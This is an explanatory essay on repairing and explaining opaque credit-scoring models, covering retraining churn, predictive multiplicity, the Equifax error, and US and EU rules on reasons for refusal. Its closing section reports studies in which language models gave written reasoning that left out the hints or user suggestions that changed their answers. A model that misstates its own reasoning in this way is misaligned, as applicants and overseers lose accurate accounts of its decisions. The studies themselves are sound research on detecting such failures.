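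American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that Upstart's lending came to $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected. The shares fell by 14.8 per cent, and analysts at Jefferies found the company's explanation "confusing". The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) describes a lawsuit that a shareholder filed in April 2026. The complaint, Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), alleges that executives acknowledged having "knowingly" calibrated the model to be more conservative. If so, part of the tightening was a decision by managers rather than a fault hidden in the model.

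Upstart has faced at least two securities suits over its risk algorithms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026). An earlier suit, from May 2022, alleged that the model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Both sets of claims are allegations by investors who lost money.

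Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the model overreacted in 2025. The economic signals soon fell back, but the model's caution may still have been right at the time. To find out, Upstart would have to know how the applicants its models rejected would have repaid. Its calibration fix may well make lending steadier even if Upstart never learns whether the model overreacted.

### Why retraining can change other people's scores

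When an overlay or recalibration is not enough, the bank can redevelop the model, usually by retraining it on better or newer data. Even if the bank only wants to correct the PDs of 2,000 people, retraining adjusts all the weights, so anyone's PD can change.

The toy network shows why it is hard to change one group's PD alone. Its formula was PD = 4 + 2d + 1m + 3·max(0, d + m − 1), where d stands for high debt and m for a missed payment. Suppose new data show that people with high debt and a clean record default at 8 per cent instead of 6. Raising the weight on debt from 2 to 4 corrects their PD, but also raises the PD of people with both problems from 10 to 12 per cent, although their risk hasn't changed. The developer has to lower the weight on the last term from 3 to 1 to bring that PD back to 10 per cent. The need for this second change is easy to see in the toy formula, but with a network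 of thousands of weights, developers have to retrain it and then check whose PD has moved.

Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, measured churn, meaning how many decisions change when someone updates a model. A rise in accuracy is a poor guide to churn. If accuracy goes from 90 to 91 per cent, the new model may keep every correct decision and fix 1 per cent of cases, so that only 1 per cent of decisions change. It may also fix the 10 per cent of cases the old model got wrong and make new errors in another 9 per cent, so that 19 per cent of decisions change.

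They then trained neural networks on part of a dataset and compared them with networks trained on all of it. The last column of the table instead shows the share of people who received different predictions from at least two equally good networks trained on the same data.

| Dataset | Decisions changed after doubling the data | Decisions changed after adding the last 5% of the data | People whose result depended on the training run |
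|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 5.0% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| US mortgage applications | 4.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

The networks' average AUC was 0.89 throughout, so the changes did not make them noticeably better overall. At a rate of 2.9 per cent, about 230 of the 8,000 unaffected borrowers in the example would get a different decision. The bank would not have intended any of those different decisions, though some would be improvements.

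It was partly predictable whose decisions would change. On the credit data, 85 per cent of the decisions that changed after the small update concerned people about whom the earlier networks had disagreed, compared with 47 per cent after the large update. A bank can therefore train several versions of its present network before a repair to get an idea of whose decisions might change. Using a type of network that estimates its own uncertainty did not solve the problem. On the mortgage data, the large update changed 12 per cent of that network's decisions, almost three times the rate for the ordinary network.

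### How much equally good models disagree

Readable models have the same difficulty. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied simple linear models that predict whether people will reoffend. One model was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best model but gave a different prediction for over 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent, the prediction depended on which of the near-best models the developers chose. Marx and his colleagues call this predictive multiplicity.

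They also show how large the conflict can get. Two models that answer yes or no can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. If the best model is wrong about a share R of people, and a competing model about at most R + ε, then:

share of people on whom they disagree ≤ 2R + ε

With an error rate of 10 per cent and a tolerance of 1 per cent, up to 21 per cent of decisions could change. A more accurate starting model lowers that limit, which is one argument for using a network where it predicts better.

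Models sometimes disagree because they are too simple. In an invented example from Marx and colleagues, the outcome depends on having exactly one of two characteristics. Four different linear models each classify 75 of 100 people correctly, but any two of them disagree about 50 people, and every person's result depends on which model is chosen. Adding one term for having both characteristics would let a readable model classify all 100 correctly, which would remove the disagreement.

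The figures of 17 and 44 per cent come from a deliberate search for models that disagree, which is not what a bank does when it retrains its model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that conflicts may be far less severe in practice than the worst case suggests, because their severity depends on how far the models' predictions overlap, not on how many such models exist. The changes of 0.7 to 5 per cent in the lending experiments are a better guide to the effect of ordinary retraining, though a bank would still have to measure how much its own model's predictions change.

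This uncertainty affects probabilities as well as yes-or-no decisions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) proposes reporting the range of probabilities that near-best models give each person.

Part of that range would remain even if everyone agreed on how to train the model, because training data record whether a borrower defaulted, not the chance that it would happen. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) estimates how much a person's prediction would change if the same borrowers had had different luck. Nobody can lend to the same people again under the same conditions, so the method uses simulation. It treats the model's PDs as true, draws a set of defaults from them, retrains the model, and repeats the process many times. The variance of a person's PD across the retrained models measures how much luck affected it. If the original PDs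 are wrong, so are the simulated defaults, and the estimate can be too low.

Chance affects observed default rates most in small groups. Among the broker's 2,000 customers, a true PD of 14 per cent would usually produce between 250 and 310 defaults, so the bank can estimate the rate well. Among 30 customers, it would typically produce between two and six defaults, an observed rate of about 7 to 20 per cent. A network retrained to correct a fault in such a small group may be fitting random variation.

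Developers can train a new network to match the old one's predictions closely. But *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) notes that the more closely the new model has to match them, the less it can learn from new data. In a repair, that could preserve the fault. Averaging many networks also reduces changes in predictions, but it multiplies the computation needed to train and run them.

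A less demanding precaution is to identify in advance which predictions are likely to change. In tests on eight chemistry datasets, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that training one extra model on a random resample of the data identified these predictions better than the original model's own uncertainty did. A bank could send the affected applications to a loan officer after a repair, although no test on credit data supports the method yet.

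### Editing what a model has learned

The pneumonia network that London discusses is the best-known example of a network that researchers chose not to repair. It was more accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a logistic regression, according to slides by Verma and Gill (2021). Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, describes the case in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. A less accurate model with readable rules, trained on the same data, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

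The researchers found the asthma rule in the readable, rule-based model, not by looking inside the network, and concluded that the network had probably learned it too. They could have tried to remove it from the network, but Caruana (2017) asks what other bad patterns the network might have learned that did not appear in the rules. They instead used the logistic regression, in which they could easily adjust the weight for asthma.

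In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) reports that a later, readable model learned more such patterns from the data, associating chest pain and heart disease with lower risk. It also gave implausible results for patients over 100, which a monotonic constraint could fix. Like London, Caruana considers the unrepaired model sound for some uses, such as insurance, but not for deciding whom to treat.

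In an additive model, developers can redraw the curve for one input and know exactly which borrowers the change affects. A network has no single place to make such an edit. Removing an input often fails too, because the network can reconstruct it from other inputs. If the bank deletes the broker's code, the network may still identify the broker's customers from their postcodes and the type of loan they ask for.

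It is therefore often safest to leave the network unchanged and correct its output, as with the rule that multiplies the broker's PDs by 3.5, which cannot change anyone else's result. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, develop similar corrections for cases where good models disagree. Their methods use separate validation data to find the regions of disagreement and patch the predictions there. They tested these methods on sets of 25 models, including logistic regressions, tree ensembles and neural networks.

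Corrections of this kind accumulate, and a bank with 30 of them has a second model made of exceptions. Some borrowers will fall under several at once. If the bank later retrains the network on data that include defaults on the broker's loans, the network may learn the higher risk, and the old rule would then multiply a PD that was already right.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training records from a network. The reliable way to do this is to retrain the network without them. Retraining is expensive for very large models, so researchers look for quicker approximations, but a credit network is usually small enough to retrain. The bank is more likely to have difficulty identifying which records caused the fault.

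Developers can limit the side effects by planning for the removal of bad records. Suppose the bank trains ten networks, each on a different tenth of its borrowers, and uses their average PD. If the bad records are all in one tenth, the bank has to retrain only one network. Even if that network's PD for some unrelated borrower rises from 4 to 9 per cent, the average moves by only half a percentage point. However, each network learns from fewer borrowers, which may make the average less accurate than one network trained on all of them.

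### Proving that the repair works

The bank has to show that the broker's customers now get PDs near 14 per cent and that the other 8,000 still get about 4 per cent. The crude overlay would pass a test on the total alone, even though it gets both groups wrong. The bank should also test on borrowers whose data was not used to find the fault, preferably from a later period, which may mean waiting another year for outcomes.

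Repeating the original tests is not enough, because the faulty network passed them. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed around what the model is supposed to do. Some compare performance between groups, as in the search for the broker's customers. Others use data from different conditions, or change one detail of a case and check that the output responds sensibly. If the network had learned to lower the PD because of the broker's code, for instance, the bank would change only that code and confirm that the PD no longer falls.

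A repair also should not depend on the random seed used in training. When comparing credit models, Tan counted an improvement as established only if it was statistically clear for every seed in a set chosen beforehand. A bank could apply the same rule by training its repaired network with five seeds chosen in advance. If one of the five versions still underrates the broker's customers, the method has not reliably removed the fault, even if the version the bank wants to use is free of it.

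Tan cautions that passing with every seed is not a formal test of all the results together. When all the versions face the same test borrowers, an unrepresentative sample can make them all look better than they are, and five seeds are too few to rule out differences between versions. The bank should also commit to its seeds and calibration method before it sees the results. Cavus warns that someone who can choose among equally defensible versions could influence the decision about a particular person while the overall figures still pass an audit.

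According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA objects that nobody can critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. A bank can at least make an opaque network's results reproducible by keeping the weights, code, seeds and a copy of the data. The Federal Reserve guidance also notes that good documentation helps a bank manage remediation.

### Finding and compensating the people affected

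If the fault was in the data, the bank can identify the people it harmed even if the network is completely opaque. It corrects the inputs, runs the same network again and compares the results. Suppose a broken feed wrongly recorded a missed payment for the toy borrower with high debt. The network gave a PD of 10 per cent, but with the correct data it gives 6 per cent. A lender with a cut-off of 8 per cent would have wrongly refused this borrower, and one that priced the £10,000 loan by its expected loss would have overcharged them by £200 a year.

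If the fault was in what the network had learned, the bank has to decide what result a sound model would have produced, and equally good repaired versions may give different results. If six of ten versions would have approved an applicant and four would not, there is no single correct answer about whether the bank owes that person anything. The borrower's later history doesn't answer the question, since someone with a PD of 14 per cent will still usually repay. The bank could resolve the doubt in the customer's favour, and it should choose its rule before it knows how much the rule will cost.

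The overlay also creates new claims for compensation. In the example, it overcharged 8,000 people by £100 a year each. If the bank finds the affected group, it can identify and refund everyone else. If it never does, it will know that its prices were wrong for both groups but not which customers belong to which.

Redress also requires records that have little to do with the network's inner workings. AEPROSER's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, distinguishes explaining a model from reconstructing a decision, which includes identifying the data, the model version and the person responsible. AEPROSER is a Spanish trade association for outsourcing companies and offers no evidence on how often lenders fail to reconstruct decisions. But a bank that overwrote last year's inputs could not rerun last year's decisions, even if its model were a transparent scorecard.

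Some of the most costly scoring errors come from ordinary software. In spring 2022 the US credit bureau Equifax sent lenders inaccurate credit scores for about three weeks. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the company had put "test code" into a live server that ran scoring models. In its *Equifax Inc. Consent Order* (2025), the CFPB called this a coding error and found that Equifax had broken its legal duty to keep consumer information as accurate as possible. The company paid a $15 million penalty, which also covered failures in handling consumers' disputes.

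Equifax at first said that the vast majority of scores had not changed and that only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision, according to Singhal (2022), in *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*. The company said that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that moved by 25 points or more, as *Scoring Mistake by Equifax Leads to Class Action Lawsuit Investigation* reports. In New York alone, the company counted about 76,000 people whose scores the error had lowered, while the attorney general counted over 77,000. Equifax settled that state's complaint for $725,000, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*.

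In August 2026 Equifax agreed to a $100 million settlement with consumers while denying wrongdoing. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026) reports that about 4 million people may be included, which is about $25 each before legal costs. The information in their credit files had stayed correct, so Equifax could recalculate the scores. But only the lenders could work out whether the right score would have changed the decision or interest rate, by rerunning the old applications through their own models.

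## Whether the reasons given for a refusal are the true ones

Suppose a lender refuses someone because its records wrongly show a missed payment. If the refusal letter lists the missed payment, the applicant can spot the error and ask the lender to correct it, but if it lists high debt instead, the applicant may never check the payment record. Both US and EU law give people some right to know why a lender turned them down. A lender with an opaque model usually has to take the reasons from an added explanation, so the right is of little use to applicants unless that explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

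### Reasons for a refusal in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot just say that they fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant.

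*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) explains that a lender that refuses credit must identify the facts that mattered, but need not describe its decision rules or say whether the applicant's figure was too high or too low. Regulators discourage lenders from listing more than four reasons. Most lenders translate the model's inputs into standard phrases known as reason codes, such as "length of employment". Some reasons come from rules outside the model, such as a rule against lending to anyone with a past bankruptcy.

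*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) lists three purposes of notices that give reasons for a refusal: revealing possible discrimination, helping people correct errors in their data, and showing them how to get a better result next time. According to the same paper, lenders use methods such as LIME and SHAP to find the reasons.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It also reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of any method that explains a model by approximating it. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that lenders using artificial intelligence may not rely on the checklist in the official sample forms when none of its reasons is accurate or specific.

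CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Bureau reasoned that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal therefore does not imply that the circulars had misread the law. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons was still in force when FinRegLab described it in April 2026, but lenders no longer have the Bureau's guidance on how to meet it with an opaque model.

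The Bureau then changed Regulation B itself. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes a rule in force since 21 July 2026. It removes the ban on disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. An applicant who learns from the reasons for a refusal that the lender relied on a factor that mostly hurts one ethnic group now has a weaker argument under Regulation B, although none of the changes concerns the reasons themselves. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects that the deleted text had stood almost unchanged since 1977. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the Act.

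### Reasons for a refusal in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, noted that the phrase "an explanation" appears only in a recital, which is not binding in the same way as the articles. They expected that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle what the law requires, and the court has since ruled on two credit-scoring cases.

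In SCHUFA (C-634/21), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The bureau told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under the bureau's argument, the bureau could have refused to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a score it had bought.

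In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

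The word "actually" rules out a plausible explanation that describes some other process. The Court's suggestion about different data resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A lender can check such an explanation by rerunning the model with the changed data, however opaque the model is.

The AI Act adds a right for people significantly affected by a decision to get an explanation from whoever used a high-risk system to make it. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring of individuals, as well as risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for listed systems to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so it is open to argument whether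 the delay covers it.

### How the comparison group can change the main reason

Even with a scorecard that anyone can read, there may be no single main reason. Suppose a scorecard deducts 25 points for high debt and 25 for a missed payment, and the lender refuses an applicant who has both. The lender can rank the two problems by how far each one puts the applicant behind some comparison group:

points lost compared with the group = 25 × (1 − share of the group with the same problem)

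Suppose also that people who have missed payments tend to lose points on other facts too, so that the lender approved none of them.

| Comparison group | Share with high debt | Share with a missed payment | Debt costs | Missed payment costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 15 points |
| Average approved applicant | 12% | 0% | 22 points | 25 points |

The main reason for the refusal is debt if the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but a missed payment if they are compared with the average approved applicant. Both reasons are true, and both come from the same scorecard.

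As Blattner, Stark and colleagues summarise the official commentary on US rules, a lender may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or use another method that gives substantially similar results. People who only just passed are likely to have more problems than the average approved applicant. If 40 per cent of them have high debt, then compared with them the refused applicant loses only 15 points for debt but still loses 25 for the missed payment.

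A notice with room for four reasons would include both problems if an applicant had only two, so their order might not matter. But when a model uses hundreds of inputs, the comparison group can determine which four reasons the applicant sees. SHAP's baseline has the same effect. A faithful explanation therefore has to include the comparison, for example "compared with people we approved, your missed payment counted most against you".

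### Testing explanation tools on credit models

Blattner, Stark and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of explanation tools for refusal notices, for FinRegLab. Two of them, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, had also worked on the case for targeted explanations. The team used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to build four models that predict credit card default. The two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used around 44 inputs, while the two complex ones, boosted trees and a larger neural network, used hundreds.

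They then took 3,000 applicants whose PD from the boosted trees was above 10 per cent, and treated them as refused. Five companies that sell explanation tools named four reasons for each applicant, and the researchers added four open-source tools. Six of the nine tools used SHAP and three used LIME.

The researchers had no list of true reasons to check the answers against, so they devised two indirect tests. One looked for applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should refuse the similar applicants too. In the toy network, the borrower with high debt and a missed payment has a PD of 10 per cent, and the lender refuses anyone above 8. Half of the people who match this borrower on debt alone have a clean record, so their PD is 6 per cent and the lender approves them. The lender refuses everyone who matches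 on both debt and the missed payment, so naming both explains the refusal better than naming debt alone.

The other test changed the four named inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the PD moved. For comparison, the researchers repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

| Source of the four reasons | Complex models: similar applicants approved | Complex models: change in PD | Logistic regression: similar applicants approved | Logistic regression: change in PD |
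|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised the PD most | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random inputs | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

On the complex models, the best SHAP tools did far better than chance, while LIME did barely better than chance. On average, LIME's reasons moved the probability of default in the wrong direction. On the logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP in the second test, perhaps because LIME approximates a model with a linear one and a logistic regression is already close to linear.

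The results also depended on how the SHAP tools ranked inputs. Two of the six ranked them by the size of their effect, whether they had raised or lowered the PD, so they can list a long credit history as a reason for refusal even when it helped the applicant. With these two tools, the complex models approved about 19 per cent of the similar applicants, compared with 4 per cent with the SHAP tools that listed only harmful inputs. A supervisor would therefore need to know how a bank's SHAP tool ranks inputs, not just that the bank uses SHAP.

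Each test can catch something the other misses. Suppose everyone with high debt lives in one postcode and the model ignores postcodes. An explanation that named the postcode would pass the test of similar applicants, because people in that postcode would mostly get the same result. It would fail the second test, because changing the postcode would not change the PD. The second test's weakness is that it changes a few inputs but leaves closely related ones alone. On the complex models, even with the best tool, changing the inputs it named as reasons brought only 15 per cent of refused applicants below the cut-off.

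These results are encouraging for added explanations because they show that some tools find inputs that matter more than random or closely correlated ones. However, they do not show that the four inputs were the most important. The data provider also hid the names of some inputs, so the researchers could not test the step from model inputs to the wording of a notice. The researchers add that their models had not been through the repeated testing and revision that a lender would normally do.

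### Credit data with known answers

Researchers can work around not knowing the true reasons by generating the data themselves. In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (2022), a Bank of Spain working paper, Andrés Alonso-Robisco and José Manuel Carbó created artificial loan applications and chose which variables would affect default. They trained opaque models, including neural networks, on these records and checked whether explanation methods identified those variables.

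SHAP identified the relevant variables better than permutation importance, a method that shuffles one input's values among all borrowers and measures how much accuracy falls. But the results varied considerably with the dataset and the type of model, so a good result on one portfolio is weak evidence about another.

This design also tests the network and the explanation tool at once. If the network learned to rely on an irrelevant variable, a faithful explanation would name that variable, and the test would count it as a mistake. To test the tool separately, a validator could use a model whose formula is known, such as the toy network, and check whether the tool reports the 3-point interaction. This would reveal a poor tool, but success on a small formula would not prove that the tool works on a large network.

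### When explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Hardly any minded that the numbers differed, since methods such as LIME and SHAP measure different things. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the applicant. One had seen two explanations that disagreed about whether the same bankruptcy counted for or against refusal.

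Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations, A and B, have in common:

feature agreement = |top k inputs of A ∩ top k inputs of B| / k

If one method's four reasons are debt, missed payment, income and age of account, and another's are missed payment, debt, income and number of cards, their feature agreement is 3/4. Only income is in the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 1/4. SHAP and LIME give different figures for the toy borrower, but they agree completely by either measure because both put debt ahead of the missed payment.

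One study compared six methods of explaining a model's predictions on several kinds of data, including records of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data than on criminal records, which had only seven inputs. They tended to disagree at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression. On the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the network's inputs in broadly opposite orders.

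The researchers then showed about two dozen academics and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either followed a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A method's popularity is not evidence that its explanations are faithful, though the FinRegLab results give some independent support for SHAP.

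The FinRegLab study measured agreement too, and the table gives the average number of reasons, out of four, that two tools had in common.

| Pairs of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, related inputs grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised the PD most | 2.38 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.51 |
| All pairs | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.50 |

The last column treats inputs as the same if they belong to the same one of 14 categories, such as credit limits or severe arrears. Grouping matters because a complex model may use payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate inputs, and an applicant would see little difference between them. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that grouping improved agreement substantially, but for the best tools it rose only from 1.79 to 2.25 shared reasons out of four.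 Two good tools would still typically disagree on almost two of the four reasons they gave the same applicant.

The reasons overlapped even less between two different models. With the best SHAP tools, the boosted trees and the larger neural network shared only 30 per cent of their reasons for the same applicant, or about 1.2 out of four. Both sets of reasons could be faithful to their models, because different models can rely on different facts. So replacing a model may change the reasons people receive even when it does not change the decision.

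*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which would let developers control how much the methods disagree. This may help if it produces a model that is easier to explain, but agreement alone would not prove that the explanation was faithful.

### Similar applicants who get different reasons

Two people with almost identical applications might expect almost identical reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far an explanation can change when the input barely does. For each case x, they searched nearby for the altered case x′ that makes this ratio as large as possible:

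L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of shares the method gives the inputs, and the bars denote distance. Suppose two applicants differ by 0.01 on one input, with all inputs on a common scale. The first applicant's explanation gives debt 3.5 points and the missed payment 2.5, and the second's gives them 2.5 and 3.5. The explanations are about 1.4 apart, so the ratio is about 140. No set value counts as too high, and the ratio is useful mainly for comparing methods.

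LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a simple linear model, but for a small neural network they sometimes gave quite different explanations for neighbouring points. A network that classifies photographs assigned a probability of 0.7308 to a picture of a dog and 0.7307 to a nearly indistinguishable copy, but a third explanation method highlighted very different parts of the two pictures.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola looked for the worst case near each point, so their results do not show how often ordinary applicants would be affected. They also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They think it should ignore the model's quirks if the reader wants to learn about credit risk in general, but can reasonably include them if the reader is tracing an output back to its inputs. A refusal notice serves the second purpose, because the law requires the lender to say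 why it refused this particular applicant. If an odd threshold in the network decided the case, an explanation that smoothed it away would be more consistent but would misstate the reason for the refusal.

A lender can still treat unstable reasons as a warning. If a tiny change in an application reverses the order of the reasons while the probability of default hardly moves, a validator should find out whether the reversal comes from the model or from the explanation method.

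### True reasons that do not help the applicant

The FinRegLab study also asked companies to find changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. US law does not require lenders to give such advice, but people see it as one purpose of refusal notices. The researchers checked whether the proposed changes would work and whether they were larger than any seen in a year of real data.

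| Model | Average changes per applicant | Applicants the changes would get approved | Changes larger than any in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The averages for the complex models include one tool that proposed hundreds of changes per person, which nobody could follow. When applicants used the least successful tools, which kept to four changes, the boosted trees approved only 7 per cent of them and the larger network 16 per cent.

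The small neural network did much better than the larger one and nearly as well as the logistic regression. This suggests that the number of inputs causes more of the difficulty than the use of a network. When a model spreads its estimate over hundreds of inputs, four of them rarely decide the result, so a notice with four accurate reasons can leave out most of the explanation. Using fewer inputs, as Rudin prefers, would help even if the lender kept a neural network.

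Lists of single reasons also leave out interactions between factors. The refused borrower in the toy example would see "high debt" and "missed payment" on the notice, but not that each counts more heavily because of the other. FinRegLab describes a model in which late mortgage payments are a much worse sign when the mortgage is large. Naming the combination would be more accurate, but borrowers might respond by paying down the mortgage and falling behind on other loans.

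Blattner, Stark and colleagues do not regard their results as a case against complex models, because advice based on a simple model also ignores how changing one thing can change others. For example, someone who pays off a credit card with a personal loan may gain almost nothing.

### When the lender and the applicant have opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues make the most direct argument against relying on post-hoc explanations for refusals. They separate cooperative settings, where everyone wants to find out how the model works, from adversarial ones, where whoever gives the explanation benefits from a particular answer. A developer looking for a fault has no reason to choose a misleading explanation, but a bank that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision may prefer the explanation that is hardest to contest.

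Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to calculate how much each input contributed to a complicated model's decision, so every method rests on assumptions that someone has to choose. The lender can choose the method, its settings and the comparison data, as well as which model to use from several that predict equally well but differ slightly in where they set the boundary between approval and refusal. All these choices may look reasonable, and an applicant who sees only the final explanation cannot tell why the lender made them. In one example, Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's result from a model that predicts income. One version of SHAP gave great weight to the first of 12 inputs, while another method ranked the ninth highest.

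Lenders could benefit from this freedom without lying. Other researchers have repeatedly shown that explanations can also be made misleading on purpose.

They argue that testing the explanations would not solve the problem. An examiner with little access can check only whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to test it properly could test the model's decisions directly and would not need the explanation. They conclude that anyone unwilling to give lenders this discretion should forbid opaque models in such cases and require readable or otherwise constrained ones.

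The comparison-group example weakens that conclusion. The scorecard was fully readable, but the lender could choose either debt or the missed payment as the main reason. A readable model makes that choice easier to expose, since anyone with the scorecard and the group averages can redo the calculation. But refused applicants usually have neither, so a readable model may be only slightly better for them than an opaque one.

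The FinRegLab results also show that some explanations are more defensible than others. On the complex models, the reasons from the best tools clearly beat random ones, but those from the worst did not. A supervisor could therefore reject some tools outright and make the lender settle its other choices in advance. The lender would still be free to choose its model, and two good models shared less than a third of their reasons. To limit this freedom too, the supervisor would have to ask which other models the lender considered and why it rejected them.

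Bordt and colleagues note that honesty is beneficial in a long relationship, because a false explanation damages trust later. They think this incentive is missing when an applicant asks only once. However, a bank answers thousands of refused applicants under the same supervisor, who can compare its notices over several years. The bank also shares some interests with the applicant, since it loses money when a data error leads it to refuse a good customer. The argument by Bordt and colleagues is strongest where the true reason would embarrass the bank, as in a discrimination claim.

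The claim that explanations are redundant once an examiner can test them applies more to supervisors than to applicants. A supervisor can detect that a model treats a whole group badly without explaining any single decision, but an applicant with one wrong entry in their file needs to know which entry to check.

Four years later, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) found that the rules still did not specify what counts as a sufficient explanation, how anyone can verify that it is faithful, or how to prevent lenders from framing it to suit themselves. They also warned that the burden of explaining models affects competition between established lenders and newcomers. A detailed standard could increase that burden, but a vague one gives an advantage to lenders that choose the most convenient explanations.

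### Whether language models report their own reasoning

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications can ask it for reasons. Researchers have tested whether such reasons can be trusted by adding something to the question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the stated reasons include it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy across 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written explanations gave other grounds for the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

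Newer models that write out long reasoning before answering did better but still performed poorly. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent. Both models are now old and the questions were not about credit, so these percentages are a poor guide to current lending systems. But the experiments do show that a detailed and sensible chain of reasoning can leave out the fact that changed the answer.

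The same kind of experiment would work on loan applications. A lender could change only the applicant's name, run each version many times to allow for random variation, and compare the decisions. If the name changes the decision and never appears in the model's stated reasons, those reasons are incomplete.

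## What performance tests show and what they miss

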